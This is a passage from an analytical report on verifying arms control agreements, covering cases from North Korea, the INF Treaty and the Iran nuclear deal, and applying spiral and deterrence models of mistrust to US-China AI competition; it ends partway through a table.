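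### North Korea's tunnels and centrifuges

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised fuel oil and help with two power reactors. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or plutonium plant inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of talks, accompanied by American food aid, a US team inspected the site in May 1999 and found unfinished, mostly empty tunnels unsuited to either purpose. The alarm was false, and the agreement survived because the two sides arranged a visit before either gave up its commitments.

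In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. They reported that a senior official had admitted it, but North Korea later denied that there had been any admission. The Agreed Framework mainly dealt with plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to an earlier declaration that ruled out enrichment. The United States and its partners stopped shipping fuel oil to North Korea. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and extracted plutonium from fuel rods that had been under seal. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

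The US charge that North Korea had a secret uranium enrichment programme was right, but it may have overstated the programme's progress. In 2007 a senior US intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that the programme was continuing. In 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. In 2024 its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring an enrichment plant.

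The response rule p > F / (F + M) assumes that responding to a real violation does no harm. Here, the response removed the limits on plutonium, which North Korea could turn into bombs sooner than it could enrich uranium. Supporters of the decision reply that continuing the oil shipments would have rewarded cheating while the enrichment went on. A response aimed only at enrichment might have preserved the freeze, but nobody can know whether North Korea would have accepted it.

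### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its early disputes were mostly minor. Hafemeister lists missiles parked just outside a declared site and ten days in 1990 when the Soviets refused to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. The two governments settled these by redrawing boundaries or changing procedures. A more serious dispute began in 1990, when East Germany revealed that it had Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith. But American negotiators had not asked about missiles held by allies, partly to avoid questions about West Germany's missiles.

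In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first flew it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was not meant for use on land, so each test could look lawful by itself. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres and displayed it to foreign officers in January 2019, but observers cannot determine a missile's range from a static display.

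Russia countered that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, and that some American target missiles and armed drones broke the treaty. Washington denied all of this. NATO governments supported the American charge, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Within weeks it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. This gave some support to Russia's complaint about the launchers, though the Pentagon said the Romanian version could not fire such a missile.

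The United States never published its flight data. The best public evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at his country and a Ukrainian official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the alarm was correct, but the American withdrawal from the treaty freed Russia to deploy the missile openly.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

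On 6 February 2026 a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China and the United States have both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but neither has ratified it and it is not in force. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports the claim that China muffled the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. In hard rock like that at China's test site, decoupling might cut the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, making a 200-tonne explosion look like one of 5 to 10 tonnes.

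The CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, said it recorded "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far below the size of about 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, so the organisation could not tell what had caused them. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a wave pattern that could fit an explosion, but noted that an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test that day. A well-hidden test might leave none, so the finding is weak evidence that China complied.

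The two sides may also disagree about what the treaty forbids. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told Michigan Public (2026) that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. Washington could therefore consider a small test a violation even if Beijing believed it was lawful.

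China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reported that no other government had confirmed the charge by mid-February 2026. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a report that Washington had been holding quiet talks with Beijing. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegation against China. The experiment should help with future signals, but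 it cannot show what happened in 2020. As with the 150-kiloton limit, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty offers better evidence only to parties that have already accepted it. Its procedures for resolving disputed claims apply only once it enters into force, which still requires nine more ratifications.

### What famous cases leave out

These disputes are not a random sample of all suspicions of cheating, so counting them cannot show how often suspicions are false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments suspect cheating 100 times and are right 20 times. If half of the correct suspicions become public disputes but only a tenth of the mistaken ones do, the public record will contain ten correct suspicions and eight mistaken ones. Governments would appear to be right more than half the time, although they were right only a fifth of the time. If mistaken suspicions were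 instead more likely than correct ones to become public, governments would look less reliable than they were.

Official records can be uneven too. Hafemeister criticises a 1993 report to Congress that spent four pages on Soviet violations of the INF Treaty and a fifth of a page on compliance, although the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles. Official records also omit cheating that nobody discovered. Without defectors like Pasechnik, one suspicious outbreak might have been the only visible sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

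A government may also use an alarm as a pretext. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, argue that officials exaggerated the doubts about Soviet yields to delay one. They quote a former Pentagon official who said some colleagues liked CORRTEX because it was useless for policing a complete ban. *Lies that stopped a test ban* goes further and says the accusations were known to be false from the start. The panel's caution in 1977 could explain the original error without dishonesty, but it does not explain why the charge persisted so long after the evidence for it was gone.

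An accusation of cheating can be true even when it is used as a pretext. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence on North Korean enrichment was the "hammer" he had been looking for to break the Agreed Framework. His motive is not evidence of whether North Korea was cheating, but it does suggest that more accurate intelligence would not have saved the agreement. The United States later left the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

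| Dispute | Signal | Was the alarm right? | Did the restraint survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests above 150 kilotons | Large P waves | No, though small breaches are possible | Yes |
| Yellow rain | Refugee reports and a few laboratory results | Doubtful, still disputed | Yes for biological weapons, but US chemical weapons production resumed |
| Soviet belief in a secret US biological programme | Assumption, perhaps US disinformation | No | No, the Soviet Union cheated throughout |
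| Soviet biological weapons | Anthrax deaths, later defectors | Yes | Only on the American side |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite images | Yes | Yes, until the US withdrew in 2002 for other reasons |
| Kumchang-ri | Tunnelling | No | Yes, until the 2002 dispute |
| North Korean enrichment | Intelligence on a secret programme | Yes, but its progress was uncertain | No |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Flight tests | Very probably | No |
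| US launchers in Romania | Similarity to launchers for cruise missiles | Disputed | No |
| Chinese test of 2020 | Two very small seismic events | Unknown | Undecided |

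## The United States' withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, inspectors measured Iran's uranium and heavy water directly, whereas governments in most arms control disputes had to judge compliance from indirect or secret evidence. American intelligence agencies agreed with the inspectors' findings. The United States left the deal in May 2018 even though neither the inspectors nor the agencies had found Iran breaking its limits on enriched uranium. Accurate verification was therefore not enough to keep the agreement going.

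### What Iran promised and what inspectors could see

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran would limit its nuclear programme, and the others would lift sanctions. Most of the limits concern enrichment, in which centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3–5% and bombs about 90%. Iran had already enriched uranium to almost 20%. The deal also covers heavy water, because reactors that use it can run on natural uranium and are good at producing plutonium for bombs.

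| What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| A stockpile of at most 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| No enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | 15 years |
| Export of heavy water beyond its own needs, "estimated" at 130 tonnes | 15 years |
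| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Never seeking or acquiring nuclear weapons | No expiry |

Under the deal's *Annex I*, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit Natanz and Fordow every day. If they suspected a site that Iran had not declared, they had to explain their concern before asking for access. If they and Iran could not settle the matter within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had 7 days to advise on a solution, and Iran had 3 more days to carry it out. The commission needed only five votes to advise on a solution, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

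Critics objected that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a small site. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. But some of the work the deal banned, such as modelling a nuclear explosion on a computer, leaves no uranium behind. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, acknowledged in September 2017 that the agency's tools for checking that part of the deal were limited.

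### Two small overshoots

The limits took effect on 16 January 2016. From then until May 2018, the IAEA's quarterly reports never showed Iran enriching uranium above 3.67% or holding a stockpile above 300 kg. Amano said in late 2017 that inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran and had placed about 2,000 tamper-proof seals on nuclear material and equipment.

Iran's stock of heavy water twice slightly exceeded the deal's figure of 130 tonnes. In February 2016 the IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes, and a week later Iran had shipped 20 tonnes abroad. In November it measured 130.1 tonnes, and Iran sent 11 tonnes to Oman. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, expressed concern about the second case, while the US State Department pointed out that Iran had not tried to hide it. Neither case may have been a breach, because the deal gives 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and requires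 Iran to make any excess available for export. The excess also had no military use at the time, since Iran had removed the core of its only large heavy-water reactor and filled it with concrete.

The inspectors did miss a violation. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad, a site in Tehran, from 2009 until 2018. Iran should have declared any nuclear material there under its older safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The items were left over from a secret programme that had ended in the early 2000s, and they are not evidence that Iran secretly enriched uranium during the deal. The violation played no part in the American decision to leave, because Israel first named the site publicly in September 2018, after the withdrawal.

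### A separate American test

Two months before the deal, Congress had passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015). It required the president to decide every 90 days whether he could certify four things:

- Iran was fully and verifiably implementing the deal.
- Iran had not committed a material breach, or had cured it.
- Iran had done nothing, even covertly, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
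- The suspension of sanctions was proportionate to Iran's measures and "vital to the national security interests" of the United States.

Inspectors and intelligence agencies could supply evidence on the first three conditions. The fourth depended on a political judgement about the value of the deal, and Iran could fail it while complying with every limit. The act also required regular reports on Iran's missiles, support for terrorism and human rights record, none of which the deal restricted. If the president did not certify, Congress could restore sanctions through a fast-track bill, but the failure to certify did not by itself end the deal.

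President Trump certified the deal in April and July 2017 but refused to certify it on 13 October. His administration based the refusal on the fourth condition. Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state, had accepted in September that Iran was in technical compliance, and Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, told Congress in early October that the intelligence agencies believed Iran was complying overall. Congress did not restore the sanctions. In January 2018 Trump suspended them again, but said he would not do so again unless European governments agreed to fix what he saw as the deal's flaws.

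As with false alarms, the chance of at least one refusal grows with the number of reviews. Even if Iran complied throughout, an independent 1% chance of refusal every 90 days would mean a 33% chance of at least one refusal over ten years.

### Cheating or a bad bargain

In his October speech, Trump accused Iran of intimidating inspectors and of "multiple violations", citing the heavy-water overshoots. He also complained about the deal's terms. When he announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018, he mainly attacked those terms, calling the agreement a "horrible, one-sided deal".

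Trump described the deal's expiry dates accurately. The cap on centrifuges would have lapsed in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment and the stockpile in January 2031. He argued that Iran could then move quickly towards a bomb. Supporters of the deal replied that Iran would still be bound by its promise never to build one and by its older inspection agreement, and that leaving would put the limits at risk years before they expired.

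Trump also objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles, and that the money from sanctions relief helped Iran support armed groups across the Middle East. Neither was a claim that Iran had broken the deal. The negotiators had left both subjects out, and the United States had kept separate sanctions on Iran over them. European governments shared some of these concerns. President Macron of France proposed further talks on missiles, Iran's activities in the region and the period after the deal's nuclear limits expired, but wanted to keep the existing deal in the meantime.

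Israel came closest to accusing Iran of cheating. On 30 April 2018 its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented an archive on nuclear weapons work that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse, containing about 55,000 pages and as many computer files. Most of the work dated from before 2004. The IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, and had found no credible sign of such work after 2009. The White House first responded that Iran "has" a secret weapons programme, then changed the verb to "had" and blamed a clerical error. The correction turned an accusation of a current violation into a description of history that the inspectors largely knew.

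The archive still counted against Iran. As part of the deal, Iran had agreed to help the IAEA clear up questions about its past work, and it had denied ever having a weapons programme. Trump called the documents proof that Iran's promise was a lie. Netanyahu's critics concluded instead that a government with this history needed the closest possible inspection. Britain, France and Germany noted after the withdrawal that, according to the IAEA, Iran was still keeping to the limits. Amano confirmed this the next day.

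The response rule, p > F / (F + M), explains why more inspections could not have settled the argument. Inspections can only change p, the probability of cheating. Trump thought the United States would be better off outside the deal even if Iran complied, which makes F, the harm from a mistaken response, negative. If F is −1 and M is 3, for example, the threshold is −50%, and every probability is above it. A government with those values should leave even if it is certain that its rival has complied.

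### How the limits came off

US sanctions returned in August and November 2018. Iran had stated in the text of the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The American withdrawal therefore met Iran's trigger, and the evidence for it was a public announcement. But Iran kept to the main limits for another year. In January 2019, CIA director Gina Haspel told the Senate that Iran was still technically in compliance.

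In May 2019, after the United States moved to stop Iran's remaining oil sales, Iran announced that it would drop its commitments in stages. It said it would reverse the steps if the other parties gave it the promised economic benefits.

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the 300 kg limit and enriched uranium to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Stopped observing limits on centrifuge research |
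| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Announced that it would no longer limit the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% |
| February 2021 | Ended the additional inspections it had accepted under the deal |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% |
| June 2022 | Removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras |

Talks to restore the deal nearly succeeded in 2021 and 2022. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board declared that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and a ceasefire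 followed two days later.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. If enriched further, that was enough for ten bombs by the agency's yardstick of about 42 kg each. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. In late August, Britain, France and Germany started the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the step was valid.

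A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran during nuclear talks. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026) reports that Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a key reason for the war. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* notes that the attacks hit nuclear facilities again. After a ceasefire on 8 April, the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran again promised never to develop nuclear weapons, and the two governments agreed that Iran's enriched uranium should at least be diluted in Iran under IAEA supervision. They left the future of enrichment to later talks, and the United States promised to end all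 its sanctions under a final deal.

Fighting resumed within weeks, and the deadline for a final deal passed on 17 August without one. On 5 December, Iran's foreign minister said the memorandum was still an "available basis" for negotiations if Washington was serious, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Tehran has also refused to send its enriched uranium abroad.

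Inspectors now know far less than in 2018, and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites has made it much harder to judge how close the country is to a weapon. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the highly enriched uranium is still unaccounted for, and that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The United States and its European allies accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the agency replies that this accusation blames the victim of the attacks for their effects, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

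### How far the withdrawal caused this

The withdrawal very probably caused Iran's first breaches. Iran had warned in 2015 how it would respond to renewed sanctions, kept to the limits for a year after the United States left in May 2018, and then announced each breach as a response. A government that only wanted an excuse to enrich more could have stopped complying as soon as the United States left.

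The link to 60% enrichment is weaker. In December 2020, days after the assassination of the country's leading nuclear weapons scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, just after sabotage at Natanz and during negotiations with a new American president who wanted to return to the deal. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. But Iran also chose a level of enrichment with little civilian justification. Its refusal to explain the old uranium traces was among the obstacles to restoring the deal.

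The wars had other causes too, including Israel's conflict with Iran's allies after October 2023, and Israel and the United States chose to attack. The deal's cap on centrifuges was due to lapse in January 2026, so defenders of the withdrawal can also argue that the deal would only have postponed the crisis. But the cap on the stockpile would have lasted until 2031. In June 2025 Iran had almost 9,900 kg of enriched uranium, about 49 times what the deal allowed. If the deal had survived and Iran had kept to it, the main nuclear argument for bombing would have been much weaker in both years.

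### Two judges and an open exit

IAEA inspectors compared quantities with the deal's limits, while the American president also had to decide whether the deal served American interests. Iran could satisfy the inspectors by shipping out heavy water, but nothing it did at Natanz could change the deal's expiry dates or extend the deal to missiles.

The United States could also leave without showing that Iran had broken the deal. The deal had a dispute procedure of about five weeks, after which a party could stop carrying out its commitments over an unresolved breach, but the United States did not use it. The Obama administration had described the deal as a set of political commitments, not a treaty, and had not asked the Senate to approve it, so under American law the next president could end US participation on his own.

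An AI agreement could have the same weakness. Suppose A and B cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and A's legislature requires its president to certify every quarter that the cap is vital to national security. B could open every data centre to inspectors and still lose the agreement after an election in A. That possibility also gives B less reason to comply. With the payoffs used earlier, tit-for-tat deters a single defection only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. A 70% chance is therefore enough, but if A also has a 10% chance of leaving for unrelated reasons before each new round, the chance falls to 63% and B does better by cheating.

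A legislature could reduce this risk by limiting the regular certification to compliance and reviewing the agreement's value less often, on dates both sides know in advance. It could not safely rule out reviewing the agreement's value, because a limit on AI training can stop being worthwhile even when everyone obeys it. As algorithms improve, training runs within the limit produce more capable models, so a government that called the limit worthless after a few years might be right.

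## How rivals misread each other's motives

Inspectors can count centrifuges or chips, but a government also has to judge why its rival wants them. If it thinks the rival seeks dominance, it will tend to treat an ambiguous alarm as proof of cheating, but if it thinks the rival is only afraid, it will first look for an innocent explanation. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates three sources of conflict: uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, inaccurate observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what it believes. Verification helps most with inaccurate observation.

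### Fear and appeasement

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of conflict between rivals. The first is the spiral model. Suppose A builds a large data centre because it fears falling behind. A knows it has no hostile plans and assumes B knows this too. But B sees only a rival gaining computing power, so it expands its own. A thinks B had no reason to be afraid, so it takes the expansion as a sign of hostility and builds more. B then reasons the same way about A. Each round gives both sides more reason to worry, although both wanted only to be safe.

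MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's argument, offers three explanations for such spirals. People tend to believe that circumstances forced their own aggressive acts, and that the other side knows this. Schoolbooks leave out the harm a nation has done to others, so foreign complaints look like malice. Governments also wrongly expect a threatened state to give in rather than resist.

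In the deterrence model, the mistake is leniency. A makes a concession and expects goodwill in return, but B concludes that pressure works and demands more. When A finally refuses, B doesn't believe the warning and goes too far.

The spiral model raises the threshold in the response rule, p > F / (F + M), and the deterrence model lowers it. In a spiral, a mistaken response does great harm because it convinces an innocent rival that A is hostile, so F is large and A should wait for strong evidence. Under the deterrence model, an unanswered violation invites bigger ones, so M is large and A should respond sooner.

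According to the MIT notes, which model applies depends on whether the other state has aims beyond those it declares, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, whether a concession would help it take more, and how it sees itself. The first test is the hardest to apply, because the rival's aims are what A is trying to find out. Conceding AI chips is risky on the fourth test, since a rival that gains 100,000 of them can train models it could not have trained before. The fifth test matters because an aggressor that knows it is one will see a concession as weakness, while one that sincerely believes it is the victim may calm down. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure one is harder to deal with.

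In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and that this held back research. In one of Van Evera's three types, a state knows that its measures threaten others but takes them anyway to secure itself, so correcting its perceptions would not stop the spiral.

### How suspicion can grow without bias

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that even rational states can become wrongly suspicious. In his model, a state is either greedy or a security seeker, and its rival cannot tell which. Frightened security seekers sometimes build weapons, but greedy states do so more often, so a build-up is evidence of greed even when the state arming itself only wants to be safe.

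Suppose A sees a 70% chance that B is a security seeker. A estimates that 50% of security seekers would launch a huge AI project, compared with 90% of greedy states. When B launches one, the chance that B is a security seeker falls to

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 56%.

If 50% of security seekers would launch a second project, seeing one lowers the chance that A's rival is a security seeker to 42%. But if A had expanded its own computing in the meantime, many more security seekers would have launched a second project in response. If that share is 85%, the chance falls only to 55%. In Jervis's psychological account, A's error is to keep using 50% because it does not see its own expansion as a threat.

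*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) reports a laboratory test of a version of Kydd's theory in which each player is either a security seeker or greedy. A security seeker gets 2 points from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival, while a greedy player gets 1 and 2. Either type loses 1 point when exploited and gets 0 if both compete. With these payoffs, a security seeker should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival is also a security seeker.

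Restraint can rebuild trust if it costs a greedy state more than it is willing to pay. Suppose the players move twice, and the first round has stakes *a* times as large as the second. Holding back in the first round always costs a greedy player *a* points, but may let it exploit a trusting rival for 2 points later. If *t* is the chance that the rival is a security seeker, a greedy player holds back only while *a* is below 2*t*. A security seeker has more to gain from cooperation, so when *t* is below one half it will hold back up to a higher level. First-round restraint therefore separates the two types when

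2t < a < 2t / (1 − 2t).

If *t* is one third, any first step with stakes between 0.67 and 2 will work. Kydd argues that a suitable first step exists however low trust is, and the formula gives the same result. But if *t* is 10%, the stakes must lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and states that cannot measure each other's payoffs would probably miss such a narrow range.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates at Purdue University, play this game. Security seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first-round stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, but nearly 85% when the first-round stakes were twice the second-round stakes. As the theory predicts, cooperation was better evidence that a player was a security seeker when more was at stake in the first round. But when players began with a one-in-three chance of facing a security seeker, pairs of security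 seekers failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd applies the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reassurance of the West included real military cuts. The German kaiser tried to reassure Britain with words. Kydd recounts that in a 1907 interview with a British newspaper, the kaiser claimed that Germany was building its navy to use against Japan, but relations with Britain got worse.

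### Evidence from history

The standard examples are the two world wars. According to *Jervis War and Misperception*, a set of reading notes on a later article, the First World War fits the spiral model and the Second fits the deterrence model, though the Second would have happened even without the misperceptions. The First is also a doubtful case of misperception. Kydd points out that many historians find aggressive motives among the continental powers before 1914, and cites Fritz Fischer's work on German war aims. If Fischer was right, Germany's neighbours had good reason to fear it.

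Jervis (1988) concluded in *War and Misperception* that nobody can say anything definitive about how much misperception contributes to war, because both misperception and war come in many kinds. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, and that this almost always leads them to compete. On that view, even two governments that understood each other well would find mutual restraint difficult.

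### Survey experiments in China and the United States

Surveys can isolate causes that historians cannot, though they mostly measure the views of ordinary citizens. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran a paired experiment on the Chinese and American publics. They found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective changed the policies they preferred, often towards escalation. The effect depended on prior beliefs. Someone who already thinks the rival is hostile may imagine it has hostile plans when considering its viewpoint.

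Reminding people of reassuring facts did not easily reduce the threat they perceived either. Bell and Quek (2025) tested this in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* with experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023, prompting people to think about trade ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the fact that each side fears the other. By contrast, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of survey data from the two countries, finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, while nationalism consistently increased it. Power may also make people see more threat. In survey experiments described in *The Damocles Delusion*, Chinese and American respondents assigned to lead a powerful country found a neighbour seeking new weapons more threatening than those assigned to lead a weaker one did.

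Americans and Chinese may also make different mistakes. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) reviews evidence that Americans tend to explain ambiguous behaviour by a person's character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes. In one task, participants moved a few objects on a grid, following instructions from a partner who could not see everything they saw. Americans failed to take full account of the partner's view in 24% of trials, while Chinese participants almost never made this mistake. But a similar study of British and Taiwanese adults found much the same biases in both groups. The task is also very different from interpreting a government's AI policy.

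There is little sign that officials read rivals' motives better than the public does. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists overstate how much the two differ. In a later experiment, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when they received new information. A committee that meets after an alarm may therefore be slow to accept an innocent explanation.

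### Five ambiguous AI moves

Before the May summit between the two presidents, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (2026) warned that each country could again misjudge who had the upper hand. Analysts also tend to treat the rival as a single actor. IST's *How China Builds AI Power*, an account of an expert panel, observes that debates in Washington often treat China's many actors and intentions as one.

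In June 2026, Feith told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that export controls on chips were important to American technology, prosperity and national security. *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, a 2025 opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats such measures as an attempt to hold China back. Washington does mean to limit China's AI, so Beijing reads the policy's effect correctly, and the dispute is over whether the motive is protection or containment. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls pushed Chinese companies towards self-reliance. An American official could then continue the spiral by taking that self-reliance as proof that China had always planned to break away.

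The loosening of chip controls in 2025 and 2026 did not settle which model fits. Fudan University analysts attributed Washington's mixed messages at the May summit to ambivalence, since American companies want to sell second-tier chips while officials worry about a shrinking lead. Beijing restricted its own companies' purchases of the H200s that Washington had approved. Either fear of another cut-off or a long-standing plan to replace American suppliers could explain that decision. The Strategist's *The 'regime security dilemma' in US–China relations* adds that Beijing saw even American engagement as a Trojan horse, so concessions may reassure it less than Americans expect.

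**A "Manhattan Project" for AI.** In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project to develop AI as capable as people. The commission may have feared that China would get there first, but a rival could conclude that the United States wants to monopolise AI as it would a weapon. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that rivals would draw that conclusion and might try to sabotage such a project. Some of the language used about AI invites this reading. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, head of the defence contractor Palantir, as saying of AI that "we have to dominate". It also describes how companies that warned of a Chinese threat won large government contracts, so foreigners may be mistaking some sales talk for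 policy.

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, and promised that it would bring both jobs and a national security capability. A Chinese analyst could reasonably emphasise either. Americans are similarly suspicious of Chinese spending. Transformer reports that Wang, then head of Scale AI, once told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Hao Chen of Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia thinks Americans misread the contest by focusing on the most advanced models, when the spread of AI through the economy may matter more. But even a data centre that only serves customers can have a strategic purpose. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges China to use cheap, open-source AI to gain influence in other countries.

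**Secrecy about frontier models.** A developer may hide its best model to protect trade secrets, prevent theft or keep dangerous abilities from criminals, but it may also be hiding a lead. Americans suspected DeepSeek of concealing chips, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models give Chinese officials similar grounds for suspicion. China also guards its technology. Zhang (2026) describes how Beijing intervened in a deal over Manus, an AI company that had restructured through Singapore, because officials judged that the company's technology needed approval before it left the country.

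When the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, the US government was still restricting chip sales to China. Wagman had heard similar concerns from developers at a private meeting and believed they were genuine, but thought it fair to ask whether companies that were ahead also stood to benefit. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to fear of containment and thinks the position may change if Chinese companies see catastrophic risks in their own models.

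The hostile reading treats the companies and the government as one actor, although President Trump opposed the slowdown that the companies wanted. But from Beijing's perspective, a slowdown with chip controls in place could preserve the American lead regardless of who intended that result. China's statements are just as hard to interpret. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" over AI, but a greedy state could say the same without giving anything up.

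Better evidence would be conduct that a government seeking dominance would be unlikely to choose.

| Move | Evidence of fear | Evidence of a bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|
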